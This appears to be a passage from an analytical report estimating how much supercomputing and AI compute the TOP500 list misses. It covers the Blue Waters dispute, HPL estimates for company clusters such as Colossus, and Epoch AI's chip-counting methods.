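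William Kramer, the project's deputy director, accepted HPL as a test but objected to ranking machines by it. *Top problems with the TOP500* (Kramer, 2012) argued that HPL covers only dense equations, in which nearly every coefficient is nonzero, and gives no insight into most of the methods scientists use. Some machines also entered the list while they were still in the factory, months before any scientist could use them. Since a site's budget largely decides its rank, Kramer wanted every entry to show what the machine cost.

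His most serious charge was that the list leads centres to buy worse machines. He wrote that, for the same cost, Blue Waters could have had three to four times its peak speed if NCSA had bought only GPU nodes, with very little memory and storage. That machine would almost certainly have led the list for some time, but many science teams would have struggled to program it.

Only some of these criticisms matter for counting a country's computers. Early entries matter because a country can get credit for a machine months before anyone there can use it. The complaint that the list follows spending matters less to someone who wants to know how much computing a country has bought, but they can't rely on a list that leaves out Blue Waters.

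Kramer's alternative was a measure called Sustained Petascale Performance (SPP). The slides of a talk that November, Kramer (2012), in *Is There a Life After the Top500?*, explain how it works. Engineers time a set of complete scientific programs on realistic problems, including the time spent reading and writing data. For each program they divide a fixed amount of work by the running time and the number of nodes used. They then average the results and scale up to the whole machine:

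SPP = number of nodes × geometric mean of [work / (time × nodes used)]

SPP uses a geometric mean, which keeps one unusually fast program from dominating the average. Blue Waters scored just over 1 PF on SPP on 19 November 2012. That figure is not comparable with an HPL score, and a ranking by SPP would need hundreds of other sites to run the same programs.

### How fast Blue Waters was

NCSA did run HPL on the whole machine, because HPL was among the tests its contract with Cray required. Kramer wrote in his slides that the team knew exactly where Blue Waters would have ranked and would not reveal it.

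The published hardware gives a rough range. Blue Waters had 22,640 nodes with only ordinary processors and 3,072 GPU nodes of the Cray XK7 type. Titan, the Oak Ridge machine that led the list that month, consisted of 18,688 XK7 nodes and reached 17.59 PF. At Titan's speed per node, the GPU part of Blue Waters would have reached

3,072 × (17.59 PF / 18,688) ≈ 2.9 PF

Stampede, a machine in Texas, made the top ten with 2.6 PF, so a seventh or less of Blue Waters' cabinets would probably have been enough to do the same. Titan's score is a likely upper limit for Blue Waters, because Kramer's claim that a different design would have come first implies that the actual design would not have.

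Some people doubted Kramer's account. insideHPC's *Does TOP500 Even Matter?* (2012) suggested he was probably rationalising a bad result, though it agreed that many in the field shared his criticism. A reader, citing a source at NCSA, commented that no HPL program could use both kinds of node at once. Kramer told Trader that the test had run across the entire system with "very good results". Only the score could settle the question, but the GPU nodes alone make an embarrassingly low rank unlikely.

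Another insideHPC reader wrote that Kramer's position had merit only if NCSA never submitted a machine again. Thirteen years later, The Next Platform reported that the centre was still boycotting the list.

### The defence of HPL

According to insideHPC's *Resch* (2012), Michael Resch, director of the HLRS supercomputing centre in Germany, agreed that buying machines for their rank hurts users, but he blamed the centres that do it rather than the list.

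The list's editors have replied to such criticism without naming Blue Waters. In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) write that they never meant HPL to predict how fast applications run or to guide purchases. They wanted a single measured figure that existed for most machines. In the early 1990s the main alternative, the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, had enough results to rank at most 40% of the systems. Requiring measurements also excluded "outlandish" estimates for machines that barely worked or did not exist.

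They then tested HPL against real programs. For each year from 1993 to 2014, they compared the leading machine's HPL speed with the speed of the Gordon Bell Prize winner or, for 2014, the fastest finalist. The two series have a correlation of 0.99, and the prize programs averaged about half the HPL speed.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the leading HPL score grew more than 250,000-fold over the period and any two series that both grow that much will correlate strongly. The ratio ranged from 14% to 160% in individual years, partly because the winners often used different machines from the list's leader, some of them special-purpose. The comparison supports the editors' claim that the list is useful for long-term trends, but it doesn't show that HPL ranks two machines of the same year correctly.

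The two sides were closer than the dispute suggests. Dongarra, who co-edits the TOP500, listed "bad things" about HPL in slides with Heroux and Luszczek (2016): it encourages poor design choices, serves as a marketing tool and wastes a valuable resource when benchmarking takes days. HPCwire's *HPC Under the Covers* (2018) reported that Steve Scott, then Cray's chief technology officer, agreed that the list had "caused some bad behavior" but thought a new metric would invalidate the historical record.

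Dice's *Alternative to Top500 List in the Works* (2013) named Michael Heroux of Sandia as one of the people working on a replacement. Heroux and Dongarra went on to promote HPCG, which tests memory much harder than HPL does. The TOP500 now publishes an HPCG ranking alongside the main one, but national totals still come from HPL.

### Why companies rarely submit

Reuters reports that most large cloud companies choose not to compete for a place on the list. The usual explanations come from outside observers, and the simplest is cost.

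Preparing for a benchmark run can cost far more than the run itself. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 200,000 of them hold 16 petabytes, enough for a system of about 45 million equations. Solving it at 7.8 EF would take about two hours and, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, cost less than $1 million. Kramer told Trader that some sites had spent weeks or months trying to get a result, and one week of the whole cluster would cost $67 million at the same price. Engineers would do most of the tuning on a small part of the machine, so the actual cost of preparation is probably well below that.

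The burden of running HPL can't fully explain why owners keep machines off the list, because some run it anyway. It stresses the processors and network hard, so it helps them find faults in a new machine. They could then submit the score with little extra work.

A company might plausibly keep its cluster off the list to protect commercial information. A competitor who knows the type of chip can work out the number of chips from an HPL score, then estimate how much the company spent and how large a model it could train. But this reason doesn't apply to companies, such as xAI, that have already published their chip counts. A listing would probably have brought xAI little benefit, since its customers pay for access to a model and have no reason to care how fast the cluster solves equations in 64-bit arithmetic.

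Some clusters would also score badly because their chips lack FP64 circuits and have to emulate 64-bit arithmetic in software, which is slow. The list's organisers might not accept a cluster of such chips as general-purpose.

The companies that do submit often sell computing or the hardware for it. Eagle's entry in the table published by Tom's Hardware begins "Microsoft NDv5", the name of a type of server that Microsoft rents out, so a high rank advertises the product. This is probably why Microsoft submitted it, though no reason is given in the entry. China Telecom's entry also promotes a cloud business. ServerNews reports that the machine combines Hygon processors with accelerators from the Chinese company MetaX, and that no Hygon machine had entered the list since 2018, so the entry promotes Chinese chips as well. Manufacturers also have an interest in getting their machines listed. In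 November 2025 a machine that Dell built for Maximus, a contractor to the US government, supplied 17% of the list's new peak performance, according to The Next Platform.

### From Eagle's score to Colossus

Eagle's entry gives the type of chip but not the number, which press reports usually put at 14,400 H100s. Pilz and colleagues list Eagle's 8-bit speed as 29 EF. An H100 does about 2 PF in 8-bit arithmetic, so that speed corresponds to about 14,500 chips, which matches the press figure within rounding. This is only a partial check, because they may have calculated the speed from the reported chip count.

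With 14,400 chips, Eagle's HPL speed per chip is

561.2 PF / 14,400 ≈ 39.0 TF

Colossus's 200,000 chips were a mix of H100s and H200s. The H200 is an H100 with more memory and the same arithmetic speed, so both can use the same rate:

200,000 × 39.0 TF ≈ 7.8 EF

That is 3.5 times LineShine's score and 40% of the November 2026 list's 19.57 EF total. The table shows how many H100s would match other figures at this rate.

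| To match | HPL speed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| The entry threshold, November 2026 | 2.857 PF | 74 |
| The growth of the whole list since June 2026 | 0.84 EF | 21,600 |
| LineShine | 2.198 EF | 56,400 |
| The whole list, November 2026 | 19.57 EF | 502,000 |

The estimate for Colossus optimistically assumes that all 200,000 chips can work on one problem and that a machine 14 times the size of Eagle is equally efficient. Eagle reaches 66% of its theoretical peak, and the Chinese clusters with Ethernet networks on the June 2021 list reached only 45–51%. At 45%, Colossus would score 5.3 EF, still more than twice LineShine's score. A chip or cable failure could also ruin a two-hour run, and a cluster this large has many parts that can fail. But an operator could leave out the unreliable nodes and would still beat LineShine with fewer than half the chips.

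Applying the same rate to newer chips causes a bigger error, because H100-equivalents reflect only low-precision speed. Lux, the new machine at Oak Ridge, has an 8-bit peak of 20 EF, which makes it equal to about 10,000 H100s. At 39 TF each, these would score 390 PF on HPL. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports a measured score of 220.79 PF, or about 22 TF per H100-equivalent, so the estimate is 77% too high. Other new chips may do better or worse, and one with hardly any FP64 circuits would score close to zero however fast it trained models. An HPL estimate for a newer cluster therefore requires the type of chip and a measured score from a machine that uses it.

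### Would LineShine make the top five?

Goodrich said in June 2026 that LineShine would not make the top five if the cloud companies took part, but nobody has published scores for the machines this claim refers to. For it to be true on HPL, at least five unlisted clusters would have to exceed 2.198 EF.

Colossus alone would not be enough. But at Lux's lower rate, a cluster needs about 100,000 H100-equivalents to match LineShine, and ITPro, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the 96 largest known AI sites at 15.8 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, with 2.12 million of them at the two biggest. The other 94 sites therefore share about 13.7 million, and none of them can have more than 1.06 million, or it would be one of the biggest two. If only four of the 94 were above 100,000, they could hold at most

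4 × 1.06 million + 90 × 0.1 million ≈ 13.2 million

which is too little. At least five of them must be above 100,000, so at least seven sites in total are large enough.

This makes the remark likely to be true but does not prove it for HPL. The figures are five months newer than the remark, and some sites may contain several separate clusters that could not run one problem together. Some sites may also use chips with much weaker FP64 than Lux's. The two biggest belong to SpaceX and OpenAI, which are not cloud companies in the usual sense, so a strict reading of the remark would exclude them.

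The remark is much easier to support for AI work. LineShine ranked fourth on HPL-MxP in June, according to Reuters, so two more machines above its 7.92 EF would push it out of the top five. About 16,000 H100s would reach that speed even at half their FP16 peak, and Colossus had more than 12 times that many.

### The lowest turnover on record

In November 2026, 27 new systems joined the list, making up 5.4% of its entries. Until 2012, about 190 of the 500 entries changed with each edition, according to Strohmaier and colleagues. Replacing all 500 entries took about 16 months at that rate and would take more than nine years at the current one.

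Turnover had already reached a record low in November 2020. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) described "waning interest from submitters for years", and its percentages imply about 47 new systems on that list. Two years later, The Next Platform counted 45.

The organisers say, in commentary quoted by ITPro, that growth has shifted "toward AI factories, and from capability systems to capacity systems". A capability system is built to solve one very large problem, while a capacity system handles many smaller jobs at once. ITPro adds that demand from AI companies has made memory and other components harder for everyone else to buy.

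If the shortage is to blame, supercomputing centres are building fewer machines, and the list correctly shows this. Tom's Hardware reports that the list's total performance still grew by 4.4% in six months. Two of the 27 new machines, Hanggang and Lux, supplied 563 PF, about three fifths of the performance the new machines added. If listed, Colossus alone would have added about nine times the list's net growth.

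The AI boom cannot explain the whole decline, because much of it came earlier. The average of 190 had fallen to about 47 by November 2023. By then, China's large batches of server clusters had disappeared and machines were probably staying in use longer. The Next Platform also points to the timing of upgrades and government funding, which makes some lists weak regardless of other factors. The fall from 45 new systems to 27 within a year fits the organisers' explanation better, but one list isn't enough to distinguish a shortage of parts from a gap between two rounds of government purchases.

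## Epoch AI's datasets, a count built from public traces

Eagle's HPL score helps to size another company's cluster only if the number of chips in that cluster is already known. A count of the clusters missing from the TOP500 therefore has to start from other traces, such as announcements, building permits, satellite images and chip sales. Epoch AI has assembled several such public counts. Its 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its newer tracker of data centres covered an estimated 46% of AI compute by December 2026, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

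### How Pilz and colleagues found the machines

Konstantin Pilz of Georgetown University compiled the 2025 dataset with three co-authors from Epoch. They counted a system if it had AI chips on a single campus and, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the leading system's performance. This threshold rose as the leading system's performance increased, reaching 2,000 H100-equivalents by March 2025.

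Most of the searching was automatic. A program sent nine phrases to Google, including "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster", once for every 12-day window between January 2019 and March 2025. It kept the top 10 to 30 results for each phrase, or 160 per window and about 30,000 in all. Splitting the period this way stops a few famous machines from filling the results. The researchers also searched country by country for each year.

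These searches led to over 20,000 websites. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to list every system mentioned on them, with its number and type of chips. After merging repeated names, they had about 2,500 candidates. They collected more sources on each with Perplexity, an AI search service, and checked the candidates by hand. An Epoch employee rechecked more than 500 of the most important entries, including most of the Chinese ones.

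The researchers added machines from Epoch's list of notable AI models, a site that advertises GPUs for rent, and the TOP500 lists of 2014 to 2024. They estimated the number of chips in each TOP500 machine by dividing its listed accelerator cores by the number of cores per chip, and tested this method on machines with known chip counts.

Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. Pilz and colleagues do not describe the search methods because, after earlier reports cited Chinese websites, information disappeared from some of the sites and malware replaced others. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the public version also hides the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures to one significant digit, so a cluster with 14,000 chips would appear to have 10,000. Unless Epoch gives them the full data, outsiders can't calculate China's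 exact total or check whether two Chinese entries are the same machine.

The search produced 825 entries, of which the researchers analysed 470.

| Step | Entries |
|---|---|
| Found | 825 |
| Too slow or otherwise outside the definition | −99 |
| Possible duplicates | −92 |
| Not clearly on a single campus | −36 |
| Existence or details too uncertain | −15 |
| Planned but not yet running | −113 |
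| Analysed | 470 |

The researchers tried to mark an entry as a possible duplicate only if they saw more than a 25% chance that it repeated another, so some of the 92 marked entries are probably separate machines that the analysis leaves out.

### Four tests of coverage

The researchers estimated how much they had missed by comparing the dataset with published estimates of chip production and company holdings, a total for China, and a list of large training runs. The table shows some of their figures for chips and companies.

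| Compared with | Published estimate | In the dataset | Stated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| All chips assessed | 9.6–13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9–12.5% |
| Meta's H100s | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
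| Microsoft's H100s | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google's H100s | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance's Nvidia chips | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Apple's H100s | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

The H100 percentages don't quite follow from the other columns. Dividing 830,000 by the published range gives 18–33%, whereas the listed 20–37% would require about 913,000 chips. Somebody probably updated only one of the columns.

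The overall figure of 9–12.5% counts every chip equally, although the chips differ greatly in speed. The dataset's performance shares imply that in 16-bit arithmetic an A100 does about 31% as much as an H100, a Google TPU v4 about 27%, and an MI300 slightly more than an H100. Pilz and colleagues put the H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China, at a seventh of an H100. With these weights, the published estimates total the equivalent of 4.8–7.3 million H100s and the dataset about 1.0 million, so the dataset would cover 14–21% of the total performance. Newer TPUs are faster than the v4, which would lower this percentage somewhat.

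The estimates on the other side of the comparison are weak too. The Microsoft figure relies on UBS analysts' estimate that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's 2023 revenue, and it assumes the same share for 2024. The 180,000 chips for Apple come from multiplying an estimated 22,500 servers by eight. The 0% for Apple could therefore mean that the company hides its clusters or that it never bought so many chips. The researchers write that nobody can verify such figures and that some contradict each other. They also give two figures for Amazon's cloud business, 10% in the summary and 0% in the detailed table.

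For China they used totals from the market research company IDC, which cover all computing capacity in 16-bit arithmetic.

| End of year | IDC's total (EF) | Dataset (EF) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 75 | 10.5 | 14% |
| 2021 | 155 | 18.8 | 12% |
| 2022 | 260 | 34.6 | 13% |
| 2023 | 417 | 41.8 | 10% |
| 2024 | 725 | 146 | 20% |

IDC's total includes clusters too small for the dataset, so the real coverage is probably a little higher. The dataset is less reliable for growth than for total capacity. In 2024 China's recorded capacity grew 3.5-fold while IDC's total grew only 1.7-fold, so about half of the apparent growth came from Epoch finding a larger share of the machines.

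The last test used the 25 largest training runs on Epoch's list of notable models. For 12 of them, the dataset contained a machine that could plausibly have done the work. Three of these matches are circular, because the machine was in the dataset only through reports about the training run itself, and another three are unconfirmed guesses. Of the remaining six runs, three were versions of Meta's Llama 3, which presumably ran on the same pair of clusters. The 13 runs without a match include GPT-4o and all three Claude models. Of the 25 largest Chinese runs, 16 had matches, but eight of those are unconfirmed, and six of the eight are for Alibaba's Qwen models.

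### Which machines the search misses

A search of public pages finds what owners choose to publicise. Pilz and colleagues expect that their dataset covers government machines much better than company ones, because governments are more open about their projects. A cloud company may announce its largest cluster but has little reason to describe the next ten. Companies held 80% of the recorded performance in 2025, and their true share is probably higher.

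Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and gain from publicity about successful projects, whereas Google uses its TPUs itself. The search phrases also named three Nvidia chips, the H100, A100 and V100, which may have improved coverage of those chips. The figure for the H20 is zero because the researchers left out about 30,000 that the Chinese company DeepSeek probably owns, as they could not tell whether those chips were all in one place.

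Another gap affects Tianhe-3. The dataset contains 160,000 of its MT-3000 processors but lists them at 0.0% of the total 16-bit performance, which can't reflect their real speed. The 830,000 H100s and H200s do about 1 PF each and make up 76.6% of the total, so the total is about 1,080 EF. A share that rounds to 0.0% is below 0.05%, or 0.54 EF, which is at most 3.4 TF per MT-3000. Each MT-3000 reaches up to 11.5 TF even in FP64.

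The most likely explanation is that the dataset has no 16-bit figure for the MT-3000, so the processor adds to the number of chips but not to the performance. The paper doesn't confirm this, but 8% of the systems analysed lack a 16-bit figure, and for some of those the researchers had found only a 64-bit speed. If the MT-3000 is four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, like the processors in OceanLight and LineShine, 160,000 of them would supply about 7.4 EF, or 0.7% of the dataset's performance, compared with 0.6% for OceanLight's processors.

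The number of MT-3000s is also uncertain. The dataset lists 160,000, well above the minimum of 110,000 that Tianhe-3's users gave, so its figure may include a second machine or come from a different estimate.

### Whether the country shares hold

Pilz and colleagues put the United States' share at about 75% and China's at about 15%. They consider their country shares reliable despite the low coverage because they could check China's against other data. They could not check the other countries' shares because they found no trustworthy totals for them.

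Low coverage doesn't distort a share if it is equally low everywhere. If the dataset covers a fraction c of China's capacity and a fraction r of everyone else's, then

China's true share = (0.15 / c) / (0.15 / c + 0.85 / r)

If the dataset covered 20% of China's computing capacity and 10% of the rest of the world's, China's actual share would be 8%. If the two coverage rates were reversed, it would be 26%. Coverage of "10–20%" on both sides therefore leaves China's share uncertain by a factor of about three.

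IDC's total of 725 EF for the end of 2024 gives a separate estimate of China's share. It equals about 725,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Chip production estimates put the world total at 4.8–7.3 million H100s, so China would have 10–15%. These estimates omit Huawei's chips, and including them would lower China's share slightly. Both methods give China a small share, and the dataset's 15% is at the top of the range.

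No independent source confirms the American share, but only a large error would put the American majority in doubt. If the dataset covered other countries only half as well as it covers the United States and China, the American share would fall from 75% to 68%. Removing Colossus, the largest entry, would reduce it to 70% and raise China's to 19%.

The estimates for earlier years are less robust. China's share rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, but the researchers were unsure whether the rise was real. OceanLight alone accounted for almost a third of the 18.8 EF recorded for China at that point. The researchers had hesitated to include it because its processors mainly serve as ordinary CPUs. Without it, China's share would have been about 31%.

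The size of the US lead over China also depends on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, the paper puts the United States at 910 EF and China at 190 EF, a ratio of 4.8. In H100-equivalents, it puts them at 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of 7.7. (The figure in the text, "almost 9 times", matches neither.) The ratios probably differ because the conversion to H100-equivalents divides each system's speed in the lowest precision available by the H100's 8-bit speed. A Chinese system with only a 16-bit figure would then count for about half as much as in a 16-bit comparison.

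### From web pages to satellite images

Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* now labels the 2025 dataset as deprecated and directs readers to the tracker of AI data centres. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the tracker covered 13 American sites at its launch in November 2025, with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the world's stock. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's stock, according to *AI data centers*. On 27 November Epoch AI listed the 96 sites that ITPro credited with 15.8 million H100-equivalents, and put the power available to their computers at 15.1 GW.

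An entry now covers one or more buildings rather than a single machine. The buildings are usually less than 10 km apart and have the same hardware owner or operator. They need not share a network, so one entry can contain several clusters that could not work together on the same problem.

Epoch's staff learn of sites from news, company statements, social media and other databases, then look for them in satellite images. An AI data centre has fans or cooling towers outside, a row of backup generators along one side, and an electrical substation nearby. When the staff read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

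Permits provide details that the images don't show. Most data centres have backup diesel generators, which need an air quality permit, and the application lists their number and capacity. Owners often install enough generators to cover the site's peak demand, though the largest AI sites increasingly install fewer than that.

To turn an image into a power figure, Epoch uses a statistical model of several hundred cooling products. The model estimates how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. Then

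IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's staff counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gives 210.5 MW of cooling for these towers. A permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

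The number of chips follows from the power. The 2025 dataset mostly ran this calculation in the other direction. Colossus had 200,000 chips drawing up to 700 W each, and Pilz and colleagues multiplied by 2.03 for other hardware and by 1.10 for cooling and power losses:

200,000 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 MW

To count chips, the tracker divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. Where nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch assumes that the owner installed the type it had bought about a quarter earlier, so a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 is counted as having Nvidia B200s.

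Epoch estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's staff first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment visible from above but can hold tens of thousands of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to read the images, so outsiders can reproduce the arithmetic more easily than the fan counts.

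The figures also change quickly. On 30 November, three days after listing 96 sites, Epoch AI listed 99 and raised its figure for Colossus 2, the xAI site in Memphis that now belongs to SpaceX, from 1.112 million to 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Either more of the site had come into use or Epoch had corrected its estimate.

### A Chinese site in the images

Epoch AI had to hide the Chinese sources in its 2025 dataset, but data centre owners can't delete satellite images. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) names a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia and uses such images to date the construction of each building. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch judged the first building to be in operation in June 2025 because it was structurally complete and some of its cooling fans appeared as coloured smears. Moving blades smear this way because a satellite camera records each colour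 at a slightly different moment. For another building, the evidence included cars parked outside.

By August 2026 the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C chips and 170 MW of IT power. Its compute was 7% of Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 at the time. The estimate for the Huawei site partly assumes that its buildings had the same rack occupancy as was reported for the surrounding district, about 76%. If the buildings were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

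The compute estimate also depends on the type of chip. Horinger needs about 2.1 kW for each H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 about 0.85 kW. If the Huawei buildings contained modern Nvidia chips, the same cooling equipment would imply about two and a half times as much compute.

We can infer little about China as a whole from one well-documented site. Most of the tracker's sites are in the United States, and Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to balance the collection. The tracker generally covers only data centres that opened in 2024 or later. These rules suit tracking new construction, but a country's share of the tracker is not a measure of its share of the world's compute.

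### Counting chips by their sales

Using financial reports and analysts' estimates, Epoch estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, without having to find the buildings that house them. In January 2026 the total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

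A second dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, assigns these chips to owners. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026), Nvidia has repeatedly said that its top four or five customers made up about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide this half among the large cloud and internet companies, then adjusts the result against their capital spending. To express the uncertainty, it runs a simulation that draws the total number of chips and each company's share from ranges of plausible values. The dataset reports the median with the 5th and 95th percentiles.

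The TOP500's organisers evidently got their figure of 71% for five American companies at the end of 2025 from Epoch AI. Epoch lists the five as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and puts their share at the start of 2024 at 63%. Both figures are based on who owns the chips, not who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all of theirs, so Epoch assigns those chips to the cloud companies.

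The figures include hardware not yet in use, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server manufacturer. Building and installing the servers then takes weeks or months.

The ownership dataset groups companies based in China into a single category. That category covers Huawei's Ascend chips and the reduced-performance chips that Nvidia and AMD made to comply with export controls, but not smuggled chips or chips from smaller Chinese makers. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled over 100,000 AI chips in 2024. If those were all H100s and IDC had missed them, IDC's total for that year would be about 14% higher.

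The five American companies own 71% of the chips that Epoch counts. The other 29% is split among all other owners, including xAI, the cloud company CoreWeave and many smaller buyers, so Chinese companies must own well under 29%. The dataset doesn't record where the chips are, and ownership doesn't directly show this, because American companies often build data centres abroad and Chinese companies can rent computing outside China.

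The trackers draw on different sources but also depend on each other. The data centre tracker uses the ownership estimates to guess which chips a building contains, and the ownership estimates use data centre capacity for xAI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, the group's analysis of data centres was one of the inputs for dividing up the chips. The 46% coverage figure is the compute found at the sites divided by the estimated compute deployed worldwide, so an error in the sales data affects it directly.

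If the 96 sites, with 15.8 million H100-equivalents, hold 46% of the world total, that total is about 34 million. Epoch's 90% interval for coverage gives a range of 20 million to 53 million. The total remains uncertain by a factor of more than two even after a careful count of the largest sites, mostly because of the chips that nobody has located.

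## How much capacity the list misses

The size of the gap depends mainly on the number format and on whether company clusters count. Without company clusters, the machines missing from the November 2026 list would add 10–54% to its 19.57 EF. With them, the list covers perhaps 3–15% of the world's 64-bit speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, it covers about 0.5% of the United States' AI capacity and about the same share of China's.

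### The cases side by side

| Machines | Why they are missing | What outsiders can see | HPL speed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | China's research institutions stopped submitting | Papers by several teams, with processor counts | 1.0–1.2 EF | Good |
| Tianhe-3 | China's research institutions stopped submitting | One team's description of the full machine | 0.9–1.3 EF | Fair |
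| CNIS | Probably the same halt | One paper with a node count but no chip names | 1.0–1.2 EF, if the guess about its chips is right | Weak |
| Three anonymous Chinese machines | Owners submitted them only to China's domestic ranking | Scores without owners | 0.82 EF together | Good for speed, poor for identity |
| NSA equipment | Secrecy | A contract with a maximum value | 0–6 EF | Upper limit only |
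| Colossus, March 2025 | xAI has little to gain from a listing | The number of chips | 5.3–7.8 EF | Fair |
| Company clusters at 96 sites | Owners have little to gain from a listing | Satellite images, permits, chip sales | 110–620 EF | Weak |
| Blue Waters, 2012 | NCSA objected to the ranking | Node counts and the score of a similar machine | 3–18 PF | Fair, but the machine has retired |

Errors in these estimates won't cancel out, because a research paper gives a minimum and a contract gives a maximum. Adding the two gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the total.

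The table leaves out the Chinese server clusters that fell off the list after 2019. Most are too slow to qualify today. The 226 smaller Chinese machines on the November 2019 list had a combined capacity of about 0.38 EF, which would add less than 2% to the current total even if all of them were still running.

### Adding up in 64-bit arithmetic

Estimates of the missing capacity must start from measured speed (Rmax), not theoretical peak speed (Rpeak). For the November 2025 list, TOP500 gives a total Rmax of 14.99 EF, while The Next Platform gives a total Rpeak of 22.16 EF. Adding peak speeds for unlisted machines to the measured total would overstate the gap by almost half.

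The next table adds estimated HPL speeds to the November 2026 total, all in EF.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed machines | 19.57 | 19.57 | 19.57 |
| OceanLight | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| Tianhe-3 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Three anonymous Chinese machines | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| CNIS | 0 | 0 | 1.19 |
| Allowance for secret machines | 0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| **Total without company clusters** | **21.5** | **24.1** | **30.1** |
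| Company clusters at 96 sites | 110 | no estimate | 620 |

OceanLight and Tianhe-3 together total about 2.25 EF, or 2.35 EF using Kahaner's 2021 figures. Either way, they would add 11–12% to the list's total capacity. The low column leaves out the three anonymous machines because they could be parts of other machines. It also leaves out CNIS, whose chips nobody has named.

The central estimate includes 1.5 EF for secret machines. This is an illustrative figure based on the NSA's contract with HPE, so it covers only one agency in one country. Without it, the central total is 22.6 EF, 16% above the list. The table has no figure for secret machines in China and Russia because there is no price, power draw or processor count to base one on.

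Company clusters are much larger than everything else in the table, and their HPL speed depends on their chips. The list's core counts help show how many chips a machine has, because the TOP500 counts each H100 or H200 as 132 cores and each B200 as 148. Eagle's 2,073,600 cores equal exactly 1,800 servers, each with 96 ordinary cores and eight H100s, for a total of 14,400 H100s. This confirms the number in press reports. The same calculation works for four other machines in the June 2026 data from Meuer and colleagues and TOP500.

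| Machine | Chip | Chips in the HPL run | HPL speed per chip (TF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle, Microsoft | H100 | 14,400 | 39.0 |
| ISEG2, Nebius, Netherlands | H200 | 4,992 | 40.5 |
| ABCI 3.0, AIST, Japan | H200 | 3,328 | 43.6 |
| Maximus-02, Core42, United States | H200 | 5,120 | 30.5 |
| CHIE-4, SoftBank, Japan | B200 | 4,088 | 33.1 |

Eagle's 39 TF therefore looks typical for its generation of chips. The newer B200 is no faster than the H100 on HPL but does about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much low-precision work, so it reaches only about 14 TF per H100-equivalent. Lux, which uses AMD chips, reaches 22 TF.

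Epoch AI's 96 data centres hold 15.8 million H100-equivalents, as ITPro reports. At Eagle's rate they would reach

15.8 million × 39 TF ≈ 616 EF

which is about 31 times the list. For a low value, suppose that half of the capacity is in chips with no useful FP64 speed, such as Google's TPUs, and that the other half performs like the B200:

7.9 million × 14 TF ≈ 110 EF

That is still more than five times the list's total. A central value would require knowing which chips are in which buildings, and Epoch is guessing for many sites. Epoch estimates that these sites hold less than half of the world's AI compute, so the low value leaves a lot out.

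If everybody submitted, the TOP500 would still have only 500 places, so these sums don't describe what that list would look like. Eleven servers with eight B200s each are enough to pass the current entry threshold of 2.857 PF. There must be a very large number of such clusters, and most of the machines now on the list would lose their places to them.

### China's official totals

Chinese officials publish a figure for the country's "computing power", which covers ordinary data centres, AI computing centres and supercomputing centres. They call the part that comes from AI chips "intelligent computing power". An industry ministry official gave the latest national total, 2,592 EF at the end of September 2026.

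Its size shows roughly which number format the ministry uses. An H100 has a peak of about 59 TF in FP64, 67 TF in FP32 and 1 PF in FP16. The same 2,592 EF would therefore take:

- 44 million H100s in FP64
- 39 million in FP32
- 2.6 million in FP16

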